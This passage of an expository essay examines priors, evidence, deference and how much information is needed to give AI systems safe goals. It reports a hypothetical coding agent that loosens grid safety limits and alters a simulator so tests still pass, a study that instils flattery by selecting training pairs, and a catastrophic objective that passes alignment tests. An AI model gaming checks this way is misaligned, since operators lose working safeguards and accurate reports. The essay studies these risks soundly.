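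A learner can use this formula in reverse to infer which hypothesis would have led a helpful teacher to choose these examples. Ouyang and Frank asked people to teach four rules about strings of text, such as "exactly five digits". Teachers often followed a correct example with a near miss, such as 1234 after 12345. In one setting, an ordinary Bayesian learner gave the true rule a probability of 25 percent, while a learner that modelled the teachers gave it 80 percent. In the other settings, the learner that modelled the teachers generally did better and never clearly worse. The test was easy because each learner had only three candidate rules, and the researchers had collected real teachers' examples for all of them. The teachers also mislabelled 6.6 percent of their examples, and Ouyang and Frank suspect that such errors do more harm to a learner that trusts its teacher.

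### What watching alone cannot settle

Some questions remain open no matter how many records a learner has or how well the designer chooses them. Suppose a factory logs once a day whether a warning light is on and whether a pump has stopped. On 45 percent of days the light is on and the pump has stopped, and on another 45 percent the light is off and the pump is running. Each of the other two combinations occurs on 5 percent of days.

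The light may come on at random, with its circuit usually cutting the pump's power, or the pump may stop at random and usually set off the light. With suitable probabilities, both models predict exactly these frequencies. Any given log is therefore equally probable under both models, so even a million days of records give a Bayesian learner no information about which is right.

The models make different predictions about an *intervention*, in which somebody changes one thing from outside and observes the other. If an engineer switches the light on by hand at random times, the first model predicts that the pump will be stopped 90 percent of the time. The second predicts 50 percent, because the light has no effect on the pump. If the two models start with equal weights, one trial gives an average of 0.15 bits of information about which is right. If the pump is stopped in 18 of 20 trials, the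 odds favour the first model by about 1,600 to 1.

A learner that only has to forecast ordinary days doesn't need to know which model is right, since its forecasts are the same either way. It matters to somebody who hopes to restart the pump by switching off the light. A designer who has seen the wiring can tell the learner the answer in one bit. One who hasn't can give the learner control of the switch. (Passive records can distinguish some other pairs of causal models, and exact times might help here if the light always changed before the pump. But a clock would be a new sensor.)

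### Choosing training data for language models

Companies that train language models often have more text than they can use. If a learner had all of the text and unlimited computation, selecting text for it could help only by revealing something the designer knows, such as which tasks the learner will face. Real learners can gain much more from selection because their training is limited, and selection lets them spend it on the text that helps them most.

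For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Apple researchers trained more than 500 models to measure the effect. They ranked web documents by their similarity to sample questions from standard tests and trained on the top of the ranking. To reach the same accuracy, their models needed about 48 percent of the computation used by models trained on a strong existing selection, and 21 percent of that used by models trained on unfiltered text. When the researchers ranked documents with 39 other tests instead, their models still did at least as well as those trained on existing selections, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on knowing which tests the model will face. Small models did best on the top 3 percent of the text, while the researchers projected that much larger ones would do best on the top 30 percent.

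Selection also takes computation. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a small network to score text by how useful it was to learn from. On the messiest datasets, this saved up to 46.6 percent of the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters. But training the scoring network took about 58.4 percent of the computation for one such run, so even in the best case there is a net saving only from the second run. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, point out that the best selection for a fixed amount of training can be a poor choice when the limit covers both selection and training. In one set of experiments they review, methods that used a lot of computation did best when only training counted, but methods that used little did best under small and medium limits once selection counted too.

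Designers can also leave data out to keep a model from learning something. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and phrases from the training text of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The model then predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole medical documents was far less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation.

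When a designer removes data, the remaining data may still imply much of what was removed. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026), chess models trained only on games without a single check. In positions with a check, their top-ranked legal reply matched the player's move 65 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models with full training. The remaining data didn't teach them everything, though. Another model, which had read replies to check but never trained to predict them, gave about half its probability to moves that the check made illegal. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training, models reached a set level of skill with less than 1 percent of the data a new model needed, or 3.1 to 7.5 percent including a warm-up on other data.

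A selection can teach something that none of the selected examples appears to contain. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a test with 740,000 ordinary pairs of answers, each marked to show which answer is better. The researchers gave one model an instruction to behave badly, for example by flattering users. They scored each pair by how much the instruction increased that model's preference for the better answer, and used the scores to select 25,000 pairs. Training on those pairs increased the unwanted trait more than training on a random subset did, even though the researchers had not changed any answers. A choice of 25,000 pairs from 740,000 can carry up to about 158,000 bits, which is more than enough to encode an instruction. The trait was still detectable in the selected data, since a search for instructions that would explain the data found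 ones that described it.

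## Whether the learner can recognise a better prior as better

Every saving in bits calculated so far is an average, and its value depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. The learner with the valve sensor thinks the sensor errs 40 percent of the time, when it really errs 20 percent of the time. A designer who knows the right error rate expects the learner to do better if it gives each reading an 80 percent probability of being correct instead of 60. If the learner does the same calculation with its own probabilities, it expects that change to make it do worse.

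| Whose probabilities | Expected loss when forecasting 60% (bits) | Expected loss when forecasting 80% (bits) | Effect of the correction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's | 0.85 | 0.72 | Saves 0.13 |
| The learner's | 0.97 | 1.12 | Costs 0.15 |

The learner's arithmetic is correct. If the sensor erred 40 percent of the time, the correction would make the learner overconfident, and it would lose 0.15 bits per forecast.

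### Why a learner expects its own forecasts to be best

Suppose the learner's probabilities are q and somebody proposes that it forecast with r instead. By the learner's own probabilities, its expected loss would be the entropy H(q) plus the KL divergence D(q‖r), while keeping q would leave only the entropy. It therefore expects the change to cost D(q‖r) bits. That cost is never negative. Since ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x,

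Σ q ln(r/q) ≤ Σ q (r/q − 1) ≤ 0,

and the left-hand side is −D(q‖r), apart from the choice of units. The cost is zero only if r and q are the same. So any learner whose probabilities obey the laws of probability expects its own forecasts to beat every fixed alternative, however bad its forecasts are.

A score with this property is called *strictly proper*, and log loss is one of many. Another is the quadratic score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), where lower is better. The designer expects the correction to lower this score by 0.04, and the learner expects it to raise the score by 0.04.

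The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. A learner that thinks an event is 60 percent likely has an expected error of 0.48 if it forecasts 60 percent, 0.44 if it forecasts 80 and 0.40 if it forecasts 100. It would accept the designer's correction to 80 percent, but it would prefer a forecast of complete certainty, so its agreement would not show that the correction is an improvement.

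Strictly proper scores also have a practical justification. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein uses a theorem by Mark Schervish to argue that anyone who chooses rationally will measure the expected loss from their probabilities with a strictly proper score. The right score for them depends on the decisions they expect to face.

### What self-endorsement is worth

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis compared choosing a method of learning from evidence to choosing among consumer magazines that each rank consumer magazines. You would already have to trust one of the magazines to find out which to trust. Lewis called a method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He thought you should not trust a method that fails this test, because trusting its estimates would mean switching to another method.

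But passing the test is a weak recommendation, because, as Lewis writes, "immodesty is too easy to come by." He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to check whether crystal balls are reliable, and sees that they are.

Lewis hoped the test might still narrow the choice among Carnap's prediction rules, which differ in how much weight they give to the data. Using a measure of accuracy taken from Carnap, he proved that exactly one rule is immodest on any given evidence. But if there are no data, or if all the data are alike, it is the rule that copies the observed frequency. After one toss that lands heads, that rule assigns probability 1 to heads on the next toss. Lewis preferred to give up the measure of accuracy.

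*Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (Lewis 1974) describes a repair suggested by Stephen Spielman, which is to ignore situations that the evidence has already ruled out when estimating a rule's accuracy. Spielman proved that every one of Carnap's rules is then immodest on any evidence, so the test no longer excludes any of them. For example, after nine heads in ten tosses, the rule with k = 1 forecasts 83 percent heads and the rule with k = 100 forecasts 52 percent. A learner using the first rule expects to lose 0.31 bits on the next toss by switching to the second, and a learner using the second expects to lose 0.38 bits by switching to the first.

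Later philosophers reversed the argument and used it to choose the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out a version by James Joyce. Joyce argues that any coherent set of probabilities is the uniquely right response to some body of evidence. If a score is not strictly proper, someone with the right probabilities could expect another set to score at least as well, and could reasonably switch to it. Joyce concludes that every legitimate score is strictly proper.

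The philosophers Kevin Blackwell and Daniel Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, object that some coherent probabilities are never the right response. For example, somebody could be certain that the chance of rain is 100 percent and also certain that it won't rain, without breaking any law of probability. Blackwell and Drucker think Lewis's argument shows only that your probabilities should look best by the score you care about. If they are right, a learner could satisfy Lewis by changing its score instead of its probabilities. But a learner that cares about log loss will endorse its own forecasts either way.

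### Free evidence is always welcome

A learner that would refuse the designer's correction should still accept her sensor. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had proved much the same result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

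Hosiasson discusses a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town, where the pictures will work only in fine weather. To add numbers, suppose the trip earns 100 in fine weather and loses 60 in rain, and the photographer thinks the two are equally likely. Going is worth 20 on average, and staying at home is worth nothing. Now suppose a free forecast is right 80 percent of the time. If it predicts fine weather, going is worth 68 on average. If it predicts rain, going is worth −28, so the photographer stays at home. The two predictions are equally likely, so the forecast raises the average from 20 to 34.

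The general proof compares two quantities. Let V(A|E) be the expected value of action A after the evidence turns out to be E. Then

max over A of [Σ P(E) V(A|E)] ≤ Σ P(E) [max over A of V(A|E)].

On the left, you pick one action for all the possible results, while on the right you pick the best action for each. You could still pick the same action every time, so the right-hand side is never smaller, and it is larger if some result would change which action you pick.

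The same holds for log loss, because mutual information is never negative. The learner that thinks its own sensor errs 40 percent of the time expects the designer's reading to save it 0.51 bits, while the saving under the correct probabilities is 0.44 bits.

Good's theorem uses the learner's own probabilities throughout, so it explains why a learner will want evidence but does not guarantee that the evidence will help. For example, a learner that thinks its sensor errs only 2 percent of the time expects a reading to improve its forecasts by 0.86 bits. If the sensor actually errs 20 percent of the time, the reading makes the forecasts worse by 0.15 bits on average.

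Free evidence can also be unwelcome. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who would enjoy a crime novel, but not after reading a summary that names the murderer. In another of his cases, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would take with no evidence either way, and has put a dollar in that box. If you choose without evidence, you can expect to get the dollar. If you first read a note that you think is 90 percent likely to name the right box, you will follow it and expect only 90 cents.

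Looking at the evidence changes the value of reading the novel, and it breaks the link between your choice and the psychologist's prediction. Good's proof also assumes that you will respond correctly to what you learn, but the people in Whitmeyer's examples did not. A weather forecaster that doesn't affect the weather seldom faces the first two problems.

### The same correction as a replacement and as evidence

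The learner's reaction to a correction depends on how it receives the correction. In the example of the factory that wires two thirds of its sensors correctly and one third backwards, a learner that doesn't know how its sensor is wired gives each reading a 60 percent probability of being correct.

If the designer proposes to overwrite this figure with 80 percent regardless of the wiring, the learner expects to lose 0.15 bits per forecast, because there is one chance in three that the new figure is badly wrong. If she instead offers to inspect the wiring and report what she finds, the learner expects to gain 0.25 bits. When she reports that the wiring is correct, the learner moves to 80 percent, the same figure the overwriting would have given it. The learner expects the report to help because she would have said something different if the wiring had been backwards.

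If the learner thinks the designer's reports are right only 90 percent of the time, it should move from 60 to 77 percent instead of 80. If it thinks she would say "correct" whatever she found, it shouldn't move at all.

A learner can use advice in this way only if it gives the advice some chance of being true. If 80 of its next 100 readings turn out to be correct, the record favours an error rate of 20 percent over one of 40 percent by more than 9,000 to 1. A learner that started with a weight of one in 1,000 on the lower rate will now be about 90 percent sure of it. If it gave the lower rate no weight, it will attribute the record to chance and continue to assume that the sensor errs 40 percent of the time, whatever the designer reports.

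For such a learner, the designer has to overwrite the prior. The learner expects this to make its forecasts worse, but once the prior has been changed, it expects that changing it back would make them worse, by 0.13 bits per forecast. The designer can't use the learner's approval to check that she has put in the right number, because it would approve of a wrong one just as firmly. For that she needs a record of outcomes or some other evidence about the sensor.

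### When a learner should defer

Sometimes a learner should adopt the designer's forecast outright. It *defers* to her if, on learning only that she gives an event a probability of r, it does the same. This is compatible with the rule that a learner expects its own forecasts to be best, because that rule covers only fixed alternatives. A learner may well expect tomorrow's forecast from the weather office to beat its own, because it doesn't yet know what that forecast will be. Once it hears "70 percent", it adopts that figure and then expects it to be the best forecast available.

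Benjamin Levinstein uses this idea to define deference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. You defer to a source if you expect its probabilities to do better than your own on every strictly proper score of a standard kind, unless you are certain the two agree.

Deferring to the designer makes sense if she has all the information the learner has and the learner thinks she uses it well. If she lacks some of the learner's data, copying her forecast ignores that data. In the two-sensor example, the designer is 90 percent sure and the learner is 80 percent sure, but when their readings agree, the right forecast is 97 percent. Averaging their forecasts gives 85 percent, which is worse than copying the designer's 90 percent.

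Lewis's best-known rule about deference, the *Principal Principle*, avoids this mistake. Under this rule, your probabilities should match the objective chances conditional on all your evidence. By analogy, a learner should defer to the forecast the designer would make if she also had the learner's data. If she can't take in those data, she should send her evidence to the learner, which can combine it with its own.

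Deferring to the designer still depends on the learner's prior, which has to contain the information that this designer is worth listening to. A learner could just as easily have a prior that leads it to trust a fortune-teller.

### Hanson's condition on where a prior came from

If the learner can't judge its prior by how good the prior looks, it might do better to ask where the prior came from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, formalises this idea as a condition. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he gives the intuition that if you found out somebody had just used a brain probe to change your prior at random, you would probably want to reverse the change.

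Standard models of Bayesian agents can't represent this, because in those models everybody always knows everybody's prior. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier stage at which an agent doesn't yet know which prior it will get. Its *pre-prior*, q, gives a probability to each combination of events in the world and priors that the agents might receive. The agent is *pre-rational* if

q(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

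for every event E, where p₁ to pₙ are the agents' priors and pᵢ is the agent's own. In other words, if it started from its pre-prior and learned who had received which prior, it would end up with exactly the probabilities that its own prior gives.

This condition is more demanding than it looks. Suppose two astronomers have the same data, but one gives an infinite universe a probability of 70 percent and the other 30 percent, and they attribute the difference to their priors. Suppose the first also believes that those priors were just as likely to have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe. A swap would then be no evidence about the universe's size, so her pre-prior must give an infinite universe the same probability either way. But the condition requires 70 percent if she received her actual prior and 30 percent if she received the other one, so she can't be pre-rational.

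To keep her prior, she must believe that she would have received a different one only if an infinite universe had been less likely. She must also believe that, once she knows her own prior, she learns nothing more about the universe from her colleague's. Her colleague must believe the reverse. Hanson summarises the belief each must hold as "my prior had special origins."

Ordinary genetics gives neither of them a reason to think so. If there were a gene for optimism, a child would inherit it from one parent or the other by chance, not because optimism was more accurate in that child's case. Hanson concludes that people who agree about where their priors came from should have the same prior.

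In the valve example, the condition gives the learner a reason for doubt that its own expected scores couldn't provide. Suppose the learner finds out that its figure of 40 percent is a placeholder an engineer typed in before anyone had tested a sensor. The engineer would have typed the same number whatever the real error rate was, so the learner has no reason to think the figure reflects that rate. The designer can explain why her own figure does, because she has tested the sensor.

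### Priors from a coin toss and a cosmic ray

The forum post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an objection by Wei Dai. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that other coins land heads two thirds or one third of the time. The toss has nothing to do with the other coins, and no pre-prior that treats it as independent of them can satisfy Hanson's condition. Yet the robot breaks no law of probability, and it seems to have no reason to change its belief.

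The puzzle is sharper when the robots are scored by log loss on a later toss of some other coin. If it lands heads, a robot of the first kind loses 0.58 bits and a robot of the second kind loses 1.58. If it lands tails, the losses are reversed. Either way, the average loss over the programmer's toss is 1.08 bits, while a robot that always forecasts 50 percent loses exactly one bit. So before the programmer's toss, anyone should prefer to build the robot that forecasts 50 percent, whatever they believe about coins. After the toss, a robot of either kind expects switching to 50 percent to increase its loss by 0.08 bits per forecast.

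Hanson would say that the robot should adjust its belief once it learns about the programmer's toss. The post's author agrees that something is wrong with the robot's position but doesn't know how to specify the adjustment precisely. Wei Dai complains that the condition describes pre-rational agents without telling other agents how to become pre-rational. Hanson replies that a complete method is too much to ask, and that he meant only to add one constraint. The post's author also doubts that a condition on pre-priors can persuade an agent that has no pre-prior.

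Another objection, which the post's author attributes to Yudkowsky in the discussion, is that no belief rests on an endless chain of unbiased steps, so finding some bias in your prior's origins isn't automatically a reason to abandon it. A commenter adds that there may be no reason to think the average person's prior is better than your own. That objection is fair if you have grounds to think your prior is unusually good. But if the differences between priors are random, as in the programmer's toss, averaging them removes noise and lowers the loss on average.

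The post's most useful example is a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. Its designers can't prevent this entirely, but they can set its probabilities so that, if the damage isn't too great, the robot repairs itself when it sees evidence that a ray has struck. Suppose a ray changes the stored error rate of the robot's sensor from 20 to 40 percent. If the robot takes the stored number as true, it will expect a repair to make its forecasts worse. If it treats the number as a record that may be corrupt, then news of a hit on that memory cell is ordinary evidence, and the robot will expect the repair to improve its forecasts.

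A designer can also allow for her own mistakes by building in a model of how she chose the learner's assumptions and how such choices go wrong. The learner can then treat her later corrections as evidence. But that model is also a built-in assumption, and the learner will resist changes to it as strongly as it would have resisted changes to the original prior.

### Where the designer's own prior came from

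A designer's good assumptions also need an explanation. Some come from her own experience, teachers and books, but even a newborn learns some things far more easily than others. Part of the reason is the genome, which evolution shaped long before the designer was born.

The human genome is about 3.1 billion chemical letters long. Each letter is one of four, so it can carry at most two bits, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. (A person inherits two copies, but they are nearly identical.) Comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection preserves between 5 and 15 percent of the sequence, or roughly 300 to 900 million bits. Much of that concerns livers, bones and the general running of cells, so the part that affects how a brain learns must be smaller. Nobody knows its size precisely.

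The genome helps build eyes, ears and a brain that finds some patterns easier to learn than others, so a child inherits something closer to an inductive bias than to a set of facts. A modest number of bits can still help a lot, because a learner's total extra loss can be as large as log₂(1/w), where w is the weight it initially gives the truth.

Selection put this information there without anyone forecasting anything. In a simple model with no chance events, the share of a population that carries a genetic variant changes each generation according to

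new share = old share × (carriers' average offspring / population's average offspring).

This has the same form as Bayesian updating, with shares in place of probabilities and relative numbers of offspring in place of how well each hypothesis predicted the data. If one individual in 1,000 carries a variant that leads to 10 percent more offspring than the alternative, the odds in the variant's favour grow by 10 percent each generation, and half the population carries it after about 73 generations.

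Mutation produces variants at random, and the environment filters them through survival and reproduction, much as the verifiers filtered synthetic data. If half the individuals in each generation die without offspring and the rest reproduce equally, a variant's share of the population can at most double, which is one bit per generation. Sexual reproduction lets selection act on many genes at once, so the whole genome can gain information faster.

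This history partly meets Hanson's condition. He notes that people might have evolved to be more pessimistic in a harsher environment, so a trait the whole species shares may depend on what the world is like. The shuffling of genes that makes one sister more optimistic than another does not depend on what the world is like.

Natural selection favours accurate beliefs only when they help an animal reproduce, though. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of fitness by running from a stick and 1,000 by ignoring a snake. It should run whenever the chance of a snake is above about 0.1 percent. An animal that treats every long thin object as a snake may therefore leave many descendants despite a very high log loss. Inherited assumptions also reflect the places where our ancestors lived, and may be a poor guide to stock markets or particle physics.

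### A regress or an ordinary history

Explaining what caused a good prior does not require an endless series of earlier good priors. The first replicating molecules didn't need a prior. Variants arose by chance, their environment eliminated most of them, and those that remained matched it. The designer's assumptions fit the world because a long series of physical events connects them with it, just as a thermometer's reading fits the temperature.

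Evolution doesn't solve Hume's problem of how to justify our assumptions. To argue that selection gave us reliable ones, we have to rely on fossils, experiments and the belief that nature will go on as it has, so we use the assumptions we are trying to defend.

Another post on Schwarz's blog, *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, reaches a similar point without biology. If good priors were just the ones that lead to true beliefs, the best prior would give every truth a probability of one, but that would describe knowing everything rather than reasoning well. Good priors should also lead to true beliefs if the world had been different in ways it easily could have been. We have to use our own priors to judge which ways those are. In the comments, the author calls this a peculiar position and would be happy to do better.

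The causal history settles how the data-processing inequality applies to the designer. Her evidence, E, was supposed to cover everything that connects her with the unseen data, including the winters she has lived through, so it must also include whatever information her genome carries about the world. If she builds in the assumption that solid objects don't vanish when they pass behind a tree, she may be giving the learner evidence that neither of them collected.

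## Telling an AI system what to aim for

An AI system can predict the weather better than any person and still not know what its engineer wants. Suppose she puts it in charge of cancelling ferries. It has to weigh delays to passengers against the risk of an accident, and weather records don't show how she would weigh the two. If she could have any of 64 cancellation rules in mind, all equally likely, she needs six bits to tell the system which one. The weather would have been the same whichever rule she preferred, so the records have no mutual information with her choice, and no amount of computation on them will reveal it.

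A designer's goal is information in the strict sense, like a reading from a sensor that only she has. If G is the goal she intends and D is the learner's data, she has to supply enough information to resolve H(G|D), the uncertainty about G that remains once D is known.

Human text can make that remainder much smaller. A system that has read safety regulations, accident reports and passengers' complaints might narrow the 64 rules down to four, which leaves two bits. It would still lack information about how this engineer differs from the people who wrote the text. It would also have to be told whose wishes count when people disagree.

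Knowing what people want is also different from pursuing it. A fraudster may predict a victim's wishes very well without trying to fulfill them. Even if a system can predict everything its designer wants, she still has to make it aim for that rather than for one of the many other things it can predict.

### The same behaviour with different goals

People's actions also reveal what they want, and *inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out a person's goal from them. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a system that only has to copy people doesn't need to get their goals right. But a system meant to achieve people's goals better than they do has to separate those goals from their mistakes.

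In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) model a person as a *reward function*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes the person's biases and errors. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.

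A forum post, *toy model of preference bias and extra information*, gives a small example. Somebody bids for chocolate in an auction where it pays to bid what the chocolate is worth to you. Before each sale, the announcer mentions either 60 or 0, then describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). The person bids €50 for milk chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate the bids are €40 and €20. At least four explanations fit:

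| What the person values | What biases the bids |
|---|---|
| Milk at €40, dark at €30 | The number just heard |
| The same, plus the pleasure of naming a price near that number | Nothing |
| Dark at €40, milk at €30 | The number, and the words "sweet" and "sour" |
| The same, plus the pleasure of naming a price near that number | The words "sweet" and "sour" |

The post adds two more explanations, in which the person really enjoys chocolate more when somebody calls it sweet. Choosing among the six explanations takes about 2.6 bits of information, and the bids provide none of that information. But which explanation is right matters to anyone buying this person a present.

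Further experiments could help, such as letting the person choose which number the announcer mentions. Somebody who enjoys naming a price near the announced number should choose 0, because they can then do so with a lower bid. The post points out that this reasoning assumes people want to keep their money and regard the announced number as irrelevant. Those assumptions are reasonable, but the observer did not get them from the bids.

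### Why simplicity does not pick the right goal

A preference for simple explanations gets a learner past many no-free-lunch results, so it might seem to help here too. Mindermann and Armstrong show that it doesn't, using three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

- The person values nothing and has a planner that always produces this behaviour.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
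- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

A short program can build any of the three absurd explanations from a description of the behaviour. Any explanation that fits, including the true one, can be run to produce the behaviour, so no such explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three absurd explanations are therefore within a few bits of the simplest explanation possible, at least in any reasonable programming language.

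Reversing a goal also adds almost no complexity to an explanation of someone's behaviour. A person who seeks comfort and plans fairly well can behave the same way as one who seeks discomfort but plans so badly that they keep ending up comfortable. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would try to make someone who wants comfort miserable. A simplicity prior may not prevent this mistake. It would favour the right goal by about 1,000 to 1 if the reversal took ten more bits to write, but a program that lists what a person avoids, with a planner that avoids it, may be just as short as one that lists what the person seeks.

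Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. They base their argument on psychology. For instance, the true explanation would have to account for why hearing an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and the order of questions can change how people report their own values.

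The conjecture may be false despite this evidence. Human wants and biases are complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the real wants and biases might be the shortest way to generate it. Physicists could likewise account for the history of the universe with initial conditions that list every event and laws that do nothing, yet few conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws. But there is less reason to expect a brain to divide neatly into a goal and a planner than to expect physics to divide into laws and initial conditions, and the problem of reversed goals remains even if the conjecture is false.

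People infer each other's wants every day, and often agree about what someone wants. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not learn these from observation. The paper calls them *normative assumptions*, and a designer has to supply them to an AI system.

Economists have long made such assumptions explicit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts how many a standard model needs. Suppose a person faces ten situations with three options in each. The person's choice probabilities provide 20 independent numbers, but there are 30 unknown rewards, so the observer has to add ten restrictions, such as setting the reward of one option in each situation to zero. These restrictions are enough to determine the rewards only if the observer already knows how the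 person plans, what they believe and how much they care about the future.

Many people would take €100 today over €110 tomorrow, but would wait 31 days for €110 rather than take €100 after 30 days. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when people's patience changes in this way, an AI system generally cannot learn enough about the reward function from their behaviour to identify the best course of action.

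### How much a safe objective might take to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to give a very capable system a safe goal. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. The designer's true reward function, r*, gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The system has full knowledge of how the world works, but it receives only an approximation, r̂, and picks a plan that maximises r̂.

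Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected result from a plan chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best expected result from skilfully maximising an objective that has nothing to do with r*. They expect this value to be far lower, because a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the whole world to satisfy it. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between the two values.

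Their main theorem gives the least information that r̂ must contain about r* to stay above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) × d(v‖b).

Here b is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation, and d(v‖b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability b. The number a measures *attainability*. To calculate it, you find the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about each outcome, average that probability over the ways the world might be, and take the largest average.

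For example, if v is 0.5 and b is 0.001, then d(v‖b) is about 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has an average of one in a billion, r̂ needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

The attainability factor is there because the designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be achievable. If there are 1,000 ways the world might be, each with its own set of achievable outcomes, the objective has to pick out a good outcome from every set. That takes about 4 bits per set, or 4,000 bits in total. A designer who could wait to see which world she was in would need only 4 bits.

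Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs a power grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. The designer could rule out this trick once she thought of it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

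They suggest that describing one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the first factor in their bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a billion is safe, it takes about 30 bits to pick out a safe one, even if describing it in full would take terabytes. For the first factor to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be as rare as one in 2^(8 trillion). They may be that rare in random data, which is nearly all noise, but a system trained on human records already has the information that people don't want noise.

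The weakest assumption in the theorem is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that a blackout at noon is bad would then give no information about a blackout at 12:01. As in the no-free-lunch theorems, no learner could generalise from one outcome to another, so the designer would have to specify every case separately.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Rewards are the same within a group and independent between groups, and *a* is now the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. Their argument is doubtful for broad groups. Any exact record of a year on the grid is almost impossible to bring about, but a competent operator can nearly always avoid a blackout for a year. For the group of all years without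 a blackout, *a* is close to one, and the bound in the example above falls from 4 billion bits to about 4.

### Small errors and many objectives

Even if a goal takes few bits to state, a capable system might exploit a small error in it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two trains approaching a junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes the trains crash. An agent could agree with them about the first three settings but value the crash at 1. It would pass any test that allows disagreement about a quarter of the settings, and then choose the crash.

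They prove that if people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic objective can pass every test that allows even one wrong state. But if people consider several states perfect, a catastrophic objective must be wrong about more states than the number they consider perfect. For example, if they consider a tenth of all states perfect, it must be wrong about more than a tenth. These theorems show that a catastrophic objective could pass the test, not that training is likely to produce one. The theorems also suggest that goals are safer when people can satisfy them in many ways.

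Another protection is to limit how hard a system optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a designer can supply as little information as she likes and still find an objective that improves on the contemporary value, as long as the system pursues it weakly enough. They note that their main theorem covers only objectives fixed in advance. A system that keeps asking its designer what she wants needs much less information at the start, but she must be able to correct it before it does something irreversible.

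Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, counts the communication needed when several people and AI systems must agree on many objectives. There are N participants and M objectives, and for each objective their estimates of its expected value must come within ε of each other with high probability. In the worst case, they have to exchange at least on the order of

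M N² log(1/ε) bits.

Ignoring the unknown constant, five participants need about 1,700 bits to agree on ten objectives to within 1 percent, and about 166,000 bits to agree on 1,000 objectives. Both are small amounts of data, but people may need a lot of conversation to exchange them.

Participants can need to exchange many more bits if they start with different beliefs and each message shifts those beliefs only gradually. For one such method of reaching agreement, Nayebi adds to log(1/ε) a term that multiplies the distance between their priors by the number of possible situations. With a distance of 0.1 and a billion situations, the ten objectives would need about 25 billion bits. Nayebi advises agreeing on a small set of values instead of trying to encode all of them. That seems sensible, but the bounds concern the hardest objectives and beliefs that Nayebi could construct, and ordinary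 human values may have far more structure.

Some of this information has to pass through people's judgement. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats human feedback as a chain from what people want, to what they judge, to what they report, and applies the data-processing inequality to it. Suppose somebody could want any of 1,024 equally likely things, and their feedback carries only four bits of information about which one. By Cao's bound, a system that relies on this feedback will pick the wrong one at least half the time.

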